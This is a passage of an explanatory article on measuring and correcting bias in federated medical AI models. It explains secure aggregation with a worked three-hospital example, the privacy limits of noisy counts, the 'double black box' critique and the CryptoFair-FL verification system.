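The choice of variables probably explains much of the difference. An automatic procedure kept socioeconomic status in the centralized model, where low status reduced a patient's predicted risk, but dropped it from the federated model. A second federated version, which used every variable that either site had selected on its own, including socioeconomic status, had a gap of 16.4 points. The researchers warn that some groups were small.

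The researchers calculated these rates by applying the federated model to the pooled records, which a real federation could not do. But a real federation could add up the hospitals' counts of cases, detected cases, people without the condition and false positives in each group.

Hospitals may still hesitate to share these counts. If a hospital reports that its only Asian patient tested for HIV was positive, anyone who knows that the patient was tested there learns the result. Secure aggregation avoids this by masking each hospital's count with random numbers that cancel out when the counts are added together.

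Suppose that the model detected 36, 18 and 10 cases in group B at three hospitals. Hospitals 1 and 2 agree on the random number 417, hospitals 1 and 3 on 208, and hospitals 2 and 3 on 591. In each pair, the first hospital adds the number and the second subtracts it:

- hospital 1 sends 36 + 417 + 208 = 661
- hospital 2 sends 18 − 417 + 591 = 192
- hospital 3 sends 10 − 208 − 591 = −789

The server adds the three messages and gets 64, the correct total, without learning any hospital's count. Real systems draw the random numbers from a much larger range. Repeating the process for each count lets the server calculate the overall gap.

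| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, cases detected | 160 of 200 | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Group B, cases detected | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 64 of 80 (80%) |

The server has access only to the last column, which shows no gap, although hospital 3 detects 80% of cases in group A and 50% in group B. Hospital 3 can see this gap in its own records. Each hospital could also send a 1 if its gap exceeds an agreed limit and a 0 otherwise, so that the total alerts the rest of the federation without naming a hospital. In this example, the total would be 1. But with so few patients, some hospitals would exceed the limit by chance.

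The reliability of the totals also depends on the group labels. One hospital may record Hispanic identity as a race and another as a separate ethnicity, so the same patient could count toward different groups. Patients with no recorded race drop out of the comparison, and if the model works worse for them, the measured gap may be too small. The depression study avoided differences in coding because both of its simulated sites belonged to one health system.

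Secure aggregation does not protect the total. In a federation of two hospitals, either one can subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. Hospitals can add noise to prevent this, but the noise makes results for small groups unreliable. If 30 hospitals each add noise to every count at ε = 0.5, the detection rate for a group with 80 cases across all hospitals would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. For a group with 800 cases, the error would be about 1.6 points.

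### The double black box

*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) argues that federated learning makes bias harder to find and correct. Doctors often cannot tell why a neural network made a prediction, a problem known as the black box. In a federation, the developers also cannot inspect or edit the records that trained the model. Hatherley and colleagues call this "federation opacity" and argue that it prevents developers from correcting skewed data or holding a hospital responsible for poor records.

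A federation can discover that a group is underrepresented by combining its hospitals' counts of patients by race, age and diagnosis. The depression study combined summary statistics from its two sites and obtained virtually the same description of the patients as from the pooled records. Hatherley and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that federated studies cannot provide any information about their training data.

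Their argument is more convincing about individual records. A developer with pooled X-rays can look at the cases the model got wrong and notice that one hospital labeled them carelessly. Totals do not let a developer do this or trace a bad prediction to the training records that influenced it, which some methods for explaining models require.

Secure aggregation makes bias even harder to check for. It protects patients' privacy by letting the server see only the sum of the hospitals' updates, so the server cannot tell which hospital's update is unusual or what part that hospital plays in any bias. For example, the server could not run Chang and Shokri's test, in which they removed one client's update at a time to see how this affected fairness for other clients.

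Access to every record would not solve all of these problems. If clinicians test one group less often, the diagnoses they miss are absent from pooled records too. A hospital that buys a model that a company trained centrally usually cannot inspect the training data either, although the company can.

### Proving that a model is fair

Counting a model's errors by group also requires trusting each hospital to report honestly. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose CryptoFair-FL to address this. Each hospital counts the model's predictions by group, adds noise and encrypts the results. The server adds up the encrypted counts, and a minimum number of hospitals must cooperate to decrypt the total. Each hospital also supplies a range proof, which shows that its hidden count lies between zero and its number of records.

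Ali and colleagues tested the system on MIMIC-IV records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, with patients grouped as white or non-white. The table shows the results for predicting death within 48 hours.

| Training | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.872 |
| CryptoFair-FL | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.857 |
| Centralized, with fairness correction | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.868 |

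The smaller gaps come from a fairness penalty during training, which uses measurements from the encrypted counts. The experiment is therefore evidence that a federation can correct a gap without showing the server each hospital's counts. Checking the model took about 44 seconds per round with 30 hospitals.

The test also showed that fairness results can leak private information. Without protection, an attacker who used the published results to infer a protected attribute succeeded 81% of the time. With CryptoFair-FL's noise, the success rate was 49%, about the same as random guessing.

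The system addresses only part of the objection from Hatherley and colleagues, because a range proof does not show that a count is true. In the three-hospital example, hospital 3 detected 10 of 20 cases in group B. It could report 16, which would hide its gap completely, and the proof would still be valid because 16 is a possible count. An honest hospital with inaccurate diagnoses would also pass.

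Ali and colleagues argue that the smaller the group, the larger ε must be to measure its gap with a given precision. By their formula, measuring a gap to within 0.05 requires ε of at least 0.5 for a group of 80 people and at least 2 for a group of 20. Their proof applies only to margins much smaller than 0.05, but the earlier calculation with noisy counts supports the same conclusion. A federation may therefore have to choose between weaker privacy for a minority group and not knowing how well the model works for it.

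An independent auditor could visit a hospital and check its reported counts against a sample of its records. The records would stay at the hospital, but someone from outside would have to see them.
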